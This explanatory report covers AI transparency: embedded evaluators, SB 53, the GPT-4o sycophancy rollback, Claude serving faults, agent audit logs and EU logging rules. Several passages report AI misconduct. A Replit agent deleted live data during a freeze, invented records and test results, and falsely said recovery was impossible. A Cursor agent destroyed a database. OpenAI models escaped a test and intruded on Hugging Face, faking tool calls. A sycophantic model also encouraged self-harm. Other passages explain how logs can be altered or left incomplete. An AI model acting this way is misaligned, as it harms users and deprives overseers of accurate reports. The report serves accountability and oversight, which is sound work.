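These assessors will see records that no system card contains. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can sample checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records from the run it is studying. It can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed and choose its own priorities within the run. This could answer the question about cheating in training, which customers can't investigate themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work on whether the company's tests measure what they should.

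The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Under Apollo's more specific terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what staff say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from a gap in the monitor's log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents careless remarks from becoming findings. It also makes the logs more important, because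 without them OpenAI can stop Apollo from publishing an accurate account by refusing to confirm it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It is probably the most valuable term in the agreement for outsiders, because a reader who is told that Apollo could not assess a question would not assume that Apollo had found no problem.

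OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he calls the four organisations credible and the investigations valuable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who may well use them to make the models safer without customers learning much.

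None of this helps a customer who has to choose a model today, because Apollo will publish its two reports after months of work, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the models Apollo studied. The reports will be more useful for judging how far to trust OpenAI's next system card.

### What SB 53 requires

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors voluntarily, but California law now requires some of the contents of a system card. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have additional duties.

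| What the developer must publish | Who must do so | When |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | By the same date |
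| A framework that explains its risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a yearly review; material changes within 30 days |

A developer can use its system card to publish the information SB 53 requires at release, so the law mostly sets a minimum for documents that the largest companies already published. That minimum guarantees ordinary customers little information. SB 53 doesn't require developers to describe their training data or report error rates for different groups. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. EU law requires more detailed technical documentation, though mostly for regulators.

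The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the harm that customers deal with, such as a model's unfair loan decisions or a single fatal crash. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades control.

The threshold for training computation is easy to check but crude. Training Marin 32B took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the limit, so the law doesn't require a report on it. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a new model could fall below the limit and still be more capable than an older one above it.

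Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't receive these summaries. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the companies concerned. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without exposing those secrets or details, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could compare the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR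 did with Anthropic's Risk Report.

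## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A system card describes a model at release, but developers keep changing their models afterwards, often with only a few lines of notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout.

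Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. The updated model also encouraged people to harm themselves. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that cites Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

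OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that account "relatively thin" but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

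| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the new update, known as HH |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use and users' complaints |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
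| 29 April | First account |
| 2 May | Second account |

### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. These included changes involving user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

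An invented example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a doubtful business. The main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

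Suppose one change puts a 20% weight on feedback, and another has the same effect in a different way. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when both are made, so training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

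### What OpenAI knew before the launch

| Record | What it showed | How OpenAI weighed it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | In favour of launch |
| Safety tests, mostly of help for malicious users | High scores | Could block a launch, but didn't cover sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked HH and were more likely to come back daily | Decided the matter |
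| Expert testers' impressions | The model "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | – |

The trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' ratings, their choices when shown two replies, and how much they use the product.

The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. If the employees are right, OpenAI's management had a more specific warning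 than its account suggests.

OpenAI says it had to choose between good measurements and a few people's subjective impressions, and that it chose wrongly. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so more thumbs-up ratings could not settle the testers' worry that it was too likeable. OpenAI's choice is still easy to understand, since a trial with real users normally deserves more weight than a handful of opinions.

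As a third option, OpenAI could have waited and tested the update for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have done the company little harm.

Daily return was an ambiguous measure too, because people come back to tools they depend on as well as tools they find useful. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it was still a reason not to treat more frequent use as proof of a better model.

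### Why the average rating rose

A harmful behaviour can become more common while the average rating improves, because the behaviour is rare or the people it harms enjoy it. Suppose OpenAI compares 10,000 conversations with each version. In 100 of them, the user describes a dangerous plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that endorse the plan and 40% of replies that don't.

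| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up in 9,900 ordinary conversations | 6,930 (70%) | 7,326 (74%) |
| Dangerous plans endorsed, out of 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up in those 100 conversations | 42 | 56 |
| Thumbs-up in all 10,000 | 6,972 (69.7%) | 7,382 (73.8%) |

The new version endorses eight times as many dangerous plans, and its rating rises by four points. Even if all 40 of these users had objected, the overall rating would still have been 73.5%, because there are so few of them.

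Reading conversations at random would not help much either. Only 40 in 10,000 contain an endorsement, so someone who reads 100 of them has about a two-in-three chance of finding none. A tester who describes a dangerous plan would find the problem within a few attempts.

Small rates matter because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, the hypothetical change would add 1.75 million endorsements a week.

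### What the withdrawal left in place

OpenAI said it had gone back to a version with more balanced behaviour. That version, GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had criticised on X as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The reporting alone also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But the problem was clearly larger than one bad update. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

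### The promises and the later record

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

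OpenAI has improved its testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 with a reward signal that scored replies for sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, the new default model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. The test scores alone would be weak evidence, because a model trained on a score may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The fall in real use is more convincing, although OpenAI may have counted sycophantic replies with a similar scorer.

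OpenAI later made a much smaller change, making GPT-5 warmer, and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user quoted OpenAI's notice in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result now stops a launch. By November 2025 OpenAI had added tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance to its standard review before release. It then released GPT-5.1 Instant, disclosing that the model had done slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version, though better than the August one. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since the difference was small. OpenAI's release notes list no update that it held back because of testers' impressions, but a cancelled launch would not normally appear there.

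The notes also record that in June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. It did so because this time its own automated monitoring had detected more content flags, though again only after release.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about documentation. A voice update in June 2025 came with a section on known limitations, including odd changes of pitch and sounds resembling advertisements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) documents an update meant to help people in distress, but the company published the addendum more than three weeks after the update. The five entries on tone or style between January and May 2026 list no limitations.

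Two changes in 2026 show what users can miss. On 10 January OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought before answering, and accidentally did the same for people who had chosen extended thinking. OpenAI explained this in a release note dated 4 February, when it corrected the mistake. In May it described an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in the release notes as an improvement in style and quality. An OpenAI research lead wrote on X that the update also reduced sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. Someone who read only the official notes would not have known that the previous version, in use for about four weeks, had room to improve on sycophancy.

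### Three faults in Claude

OpenAI overruled a warning, whereas Anthropic's tests gave no clear warning in August 2025, when many users were getting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the worse answers to faults in the systems that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
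| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Faulty search for the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August | Best next token sometimes missing | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 and 12 September |

The first fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic did not report what share of requests the other two faults affected.

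About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users because each person sends so many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual rate changed over time, and a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent back there. Some people therefore had a much worse month than the average suggests, while others noticed nothing.

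The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. Suppose the candidates after "The capital of France is" are "Paris" at 97%, "Lyon" at 2% and "Nice" at 1%. If the program loses "Paris", the other two share all the probability, and "Lyon" rises to 67%.

Engineers had seen the most likely token disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been masking a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. Whether this error occurred depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

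Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score hardly changes. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but at first the reports looked like ordinary complaints. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change.

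Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers. It marked the problem as resolved on 17 September on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). According to its longer account, the fix for the first fault was still being rolled out to customers who used Claude through Amazon.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, customers were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three new mistakes, this time in the software around the model.

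On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning to make it faster. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, but it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but scores later dropped by 3% on one test in a broader set.

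The forgetting bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and staff use of the product. Because of two unrelated experiments, engineers who were trying to reproduce the bug also had trouble seeing it. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible, and it has promised that more of its staff will use the same version as customers.

Many customers were still angry. Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response to their reports. Anthropic said it had begun investigating in early March, but customers who saw worse code and got no explanation until late April could not have known how seriously it was taking the problem.

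### Who may read users' conversations

Engineers investigating a bad answer usually want to see the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when they can, especially when the user has not sent the conversation as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these controls kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

Such limits protect private information. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and programmers paste in their employers' private code. If any engineer could open any conversation to look for a bug, one curious employee or stolen password could expose many people's secrets. People who knew this might stop asking for help with the problems they find hardest to discuss.

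In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company could not see how common the disturbing conversations were. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. It now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents. This could save the life of a teenager in danger, but the search also covers people who only wanted to talk privately.

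In Anthropic's case, the privacy rules were probably not the main obstacle, and the company puts more of the blame on its noisy tests. Counting the short requests that arrived at servers for long ones would have revealed the first fault without anyone reading the requests. A program can also look for Thai characters in replies to English questions, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters before each release.

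Sycophancy is harder to detect without reading the conversation, because it depends on what the user said. User reports are a good way to find stray characters and broken code but a poor way to find flattery, since the users most affected may be pleased with their answers.

OpenAI can now measure a rare problem before launch without staff going through people's identified chats. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of replies might break the company's harassment policy, before other safeguards are applied.

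A conversation can still identify someone after names are removed if it describes an unusual illness or a small workplace. Removing details also distorts the results, and OpenAI suspects this made some replies look as if they contained invented facts. Because the new model rewrites only the last reply, the test cannot show how a person would respond to weeks of encouragement.

OpenAI tests longer exchanges with simulated users, which avoids intruding on real users' privacy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the model did somewhat worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance, though the difference could be due to chance. A review during trials with real users found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI planned to investigate why the results differed, which will require evidence from real conversations.

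## A coding agent's deleted database and logs a customer can verify

When a ChatGPT or Claude update went wrong, engineers could consult their company's internal records. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a customer of Replit, had to ask the company's AI agent, which builds software from plain-English requests, what had happened to his app. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had found the app's database empty. The agent told him that it had deleted the data during a freeze on all changes and that the data could not be restored. It had indeed deleted the data, but restoring it was possible, and Lemkin had it back the next day.

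### The deletion and the agent's account of it

Lemkin is not a programmer and had been building the app for about nine days. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) summarises his daily posts, which recorded earlier warning signs. By 13 July the agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten it without asking, and on 16 July it acknowledged making up test results.

Lemkin then relied on what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, from his company SaaStr, reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze was only a chat instruction. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and the app used one database for both experiments and live data.

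On 18 July, after finding the database empty, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted everything without permission during the freeze. This was a leading question, and a sycophantic model might answer yes whether or not that was true. The table compares the agent's replies with other evidence. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quote or describe the replies.

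| Agent's statement | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this | True |
| It had orders to ask before making changes | Lemkin's account agrees | Probably true |
| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had started about nine days earlier | Probably exaggerated |
| A rollback could not restore the database | The rollback worked | False |
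| It "panicked" after database queries came back empty | None published | Unknown |

The false statement could have done the most damage, because a customer who believed it might have given up on the data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, had also announced that Replit saved every version of an app's code and data as a checkpoint. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it probably made the claim without checking.

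When an agent explains what it did, the model generates new text from the conversation so far. If the conversation still contains the command and its output, the explanation may be accurate. For anything the conversation doesn't contain, the model can only produce a plausible explanation, which may sound just as confident. An engineer can't check a claim that the agent "panicked", which is a common human excuse.

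Little evidence is public. Lemkin posted screenshots but, as The Stack notes, not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem in a post that NDTV reprinted, but Replit does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore don't know which command deleted the data, when it ran, or why the earlier queries came back empty. Some data may already have been missing, or the agent may have looked in the wrong place. A log of database commands, with the number of rows each one returned or deleted, could have answered these questions.

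### What Replit changed

Within days Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers had previously had to set this up themselves (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, promised Lemkin a refund and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

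In late 2026 the agent still cannot modify the live database directly. Replit's documentation page *Production databases* explains that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. If the agent removes a column from the development database, the change reaches the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval. This is much safer than an instruction in capital letters, although a user who approves without reading could still lose data. Rollbacks now leave out the database unless the user selects it, and users restore live data through a separate function.

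The new restrictions protect only the databases that Replit manages. In 2026 a founder who posts as lifeof_jer wrote, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that a different coding agent, Cursor, had deleted his company's live database. The agent had sent the company's hosting provider a single request that deleted the database and its backups there in nine seconds. It then listed the safety rules it had broken.

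Limits on what the agent could delete would have stopped both deletions. A log records commands without blocking them, so it matters afterwards, when the customer needs to know what else the agent changed and who is responsible. SaaStr praised Replit's changes but still wanted an audit trail of every decision, code change and deployment.

### What the record of an action should contain

A customer needs six things to reconstruct an agent's action. The table's last column covers OpenTelemetry's common formats and two popular platforms for debugging agents, LangSmith and Langfuse.

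| Item | What it could have settled for Lemkin | Do common tracing tools capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input the model saw | Whether the freeze instruction was still in the conversation | Often, but OpenTelemetry leaves it off by default |
| Model and configuration version | Which model acted, with which instructions and software | Model name usually; the rest varies |
| Tool call | The exact command and its time | Yes, though the details may be off |
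| Result | How many records the command deleted | Yes, though the details may be off |
| Permission used | Whose authority allowed changes to live data | Not as standard |
| Human approval | Whether anyone had agreed to the command | Not as standard |

The tools are good at recording what software did because programmers built them to find bugs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* makes this point about OpenTelemetry, whose formats record the agent and its version but not who authorised it or within what limits. A developer can add such details as custom labels, but another company's software may not recognise them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has "Development" status, so even the standard fields may change.

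A trace can show what an agent did without showing whether it had permission, and this gap is easy to overlook. Suppose two employees share an agent that logs into a database with one account. Ana has allowed it to delete old records, and Ben has allowed it only to read them. If the agent deletes an old record, the trace shows the same account and command whether it was working for Ana or Ben, so an investigator can't tell whether the deletion was allowed. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this gap in LangSmith, Langfuse and OpenTelemetry, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes attaching a record of the delegated authority to existing traces. Each database command in the example would then refer to Ana's or Ben's permission.

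The model's name can also be imprecise, because a developer may request a model by a short name that later points to a newer version. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model that ran. The format requires the scaffold's version but makes both model fields optional, so a log could meet the specification without identifying the model. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software supply-chain company JFrog, do not report how the format performs in use.

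A full record can also expose private information. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that always records totals, such as the number of tokens and the length of tool calls. The platform stores the text of prompts and the details of tool calls only for users who opt in. If an agent deleted the data of a user who had not opted in, staff could see that it had called a tool, but they would have to find the command elsewhere.

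### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, like the dataset digests in the lender's tracker. A hash chain links the entries in a log by calculating each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end.

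The following toy version needs only a calculator. Each entry is a five-digit number. The first digit gives the action (1 for read, 3 for delete, 4 for send a message), and the other four give the number of items. H is the remainder after dividing by 97, and the chain starts from 00.

| Entry | Meaning | Previous fingerprint joined to entry | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11206 | Read 1,206 records | 0011206 | 51 |
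| 31206 | Delete 1,206 records | 5131206 | 03 |
| 40001 | Send 1 message | 0340001 | 16 |

Suppose someone now changes the second entry from 31206 to 11206, so that the deletion looks like a harmless read. Anyone who checks the log will find that the remainder of 5111206 is 82, but the stored fingerprint is 03. If the editor replaces 03 with 82, the third entry no longer matches, because the remainder of 8240001 is 45 and its stored fingerprint is 16. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

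| Version of the log | Stored fingerprints | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51, 03, 16 | Passes |
| Second entry altered | 51, 03, 16 | Fails at the second entry |
| Second entry and its fingerprint altered | 51, 82, 16 | Fails at the third entry |
| All later fingerprints recalculated | 51, 82, 45 | Passes |

A remainder is far too weak for real use. For example, changing 1,206 deleted records to 1,303 leaves the fingerprint at 03, because the two numbers differ by 97. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

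### Why signatures and outside copies are needed

The last row of the table shows the real weakness of a hash chain. Someone who alters the log can recalculate the fingerprints in a fraction of a second, and the altered log then passes every check. Cutting off the end is even easier, because the original log without its third entry is still a valid log of two entries.

A digital signature prevents some of this. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the latest fingerprint, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. An intruder or agent that rewrites the log can't sign the new final fingerprint, 45, without the secret key. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping both the key and the stored logs away from any tool the agent can call. Otherwise, an agent that can delete a customer's database could also delete the logs.

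But the company that runs the agent normally holds the key, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that when a company runs its own log, customers still have to trust the company. They can avoid relying on that trust only if someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint. If a customer has stored "three entries, ending in 16", neither the rewritten log ending in 45 nor the shortened one will match. The customer can't see what the entries contain from this copy.

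The signature is still useful in a dispute. Without it, the company could claim that 16 never came from its log and that the customer made it up.

Customers can keep copies of the log's fingerprints themselves or use a timestamping service, a blockchain or a public transparency log like the one for website security certificates. Longer gaps between fingerprints give the company more time to alter the log undetected. If a fingerprint arrives every midnight, a company that discovers an embarrassing deletion at 10 a.m. has fourteen hours to rewrite that day's entries.

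### Halo-record

Halo-record is a free program that gives customers a log they can verify. Brian Kuan, who had worked at the compliance company Vanta, announced it in July 2026 in a *Show HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Kuan argues that companies give a vendor's agent access to their data and then cannot check what it did. The vendor may have detailed logs, but it also decides what goes into them and how long to keep them.

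A vendor adds Halo-record to its agent with one line of code. The program then writes a line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It can also import records from tools the vendor already uses, including OpenTelemetry and Langfuse. Every entry has a label showing how the program obtained it, which matters because a vendor could edit an imported trace before the chain begins.

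According to the project's page, *halo-record*, each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, or 64 zeros if it is the first. The program then puts the entry into a standard layout and calculates its SHA-256 fingerprint. A customer can check the log without the vendor's help, because checking requires no password or secret key. The vendor can also send a web page that checks itself, but since the vendor made that page, a cautious customer should run a separate copy of the checking program.

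Because the chain uses no secret key, anyone can also create a valid one. The published method does not include a signature, so the customer needs some other proof that the file came from the vendor.

To protect private data, Halo-record stores fingerprints and shortened summaries of the agent's inputs instead of the originals. It removes secrets and personal details by searching for common formats (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*), so it could miss a hospital's unusual patient numbers, for example. The summaries also limit what a customer can learn. Someone who has the original command can check it against its fingerprint, but nobody can work out a deleted command from the fingerprint alone.

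The outside copy comes from what Kuan calls a witness, which periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The project's page describes the log as one "the vendor runs but cannot edit", and readers on Hacker News immediately asked why a vendor couldn't edit an entry and recalculate the rest. A vendor can do this. According to the page, a vendor can delete the entries from a bad day and rebuild the chain, yet the page also states that a chain held only by the vendor proves that no one edited it. The toy log shows that this second statement is wrong. Halo-record's claim holds only with an independent witness, and only for entries the witness has already covered.

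Kuan replied that customers would have to demand regular fingerprints as a condition of buying, and would notice if one didn't arrive. He hopes to fund the project by running a witness service. One reader pointed out that no well-known organisation offers one yet, and Kuan agreed that this was the main gap. In August he told Zorz that most users were engineers and security researchers trying the program out. There is little evidence so far that the program has settled a real dispute between a vendor and a customer.

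### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects only the events that are recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design that posts fingerprints to a blockchain, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. If a recorder watches the agent's usual database tool and the agent deletes a table through some other route, the log will be valid but won't include the deletion. A Hacker News reader commented that a vendor using Halo-record could likewise keep a perfect log of its agent's work while separately copying the customer's data.

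Incomplete logs are a practical problem in large incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the limits of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Kuan told Zorz that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs, and that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days. A person reading one action a minute would need more than twelve days without a break to read them all.

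The chain also preserves false entries along with true ones. In Lemkin's project, the agent had invented test results. If it had written "all tests passed" to a hash-chained log, later checks would have confirmed only that nobody had changed the entry. The documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a small open-source tool, calls such an entry "a hallucination with a checksum". A chain would also have preserved errors introduced by software, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's double-counted costs.

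Agents sometimes produce false records of their own actions. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident, which found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The program that runs a command should write the log entry, because the agent's text may describe a command that never ran.

A customer can catch some missing and false entries in the agent's log by comparing it with a log from another source. If the database server recorded the deletion of 1,206 rows at 2:14 a.m. and the agent's log has no deletion at that time, either the agent's log is incomplete or another program deleted the rows. The comparison is more convincing when different companies run the agent and the database, since one company running both could alter the logs to match.

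## EU rules on logs and technical documentation

The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, whereas companies that sell AI agents can now choose whether to install Halo-record or any other logging program. The provider, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must build in automatic logging and document how it developed and tested the system. The deployer, usually a customer, must monitor the system in use and keep the logs it controls.

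The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover, such as a medical device. A coding agent like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database is in neither group unless someone uses it for a listed purpose. Article 12, the logging rule, does not apply directly to road vehicles because they come under their own laws.

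### Development records and operating logs

| | Records of development | Logs of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 11 and Annex IV | Article 12 |
| Who or what creates them | The provider's staff, before release and after relevant changes | The system, while people use it |
| Typical contents | Design choices, data sources, test results | Times, inputs, outputs, errors |
| Minimum storage | Ten years after release (Article 18) | Six months, for the logs each company controls (Articles 19 and 26) |
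| Who can read them | Provider; authorities on request | Provider or deployer; authorities on request |
| Comparable record | The invented lender's training runs | The labels and paths in the Uber car's log |

Investigators often need both kinds, as they did in Tempe.

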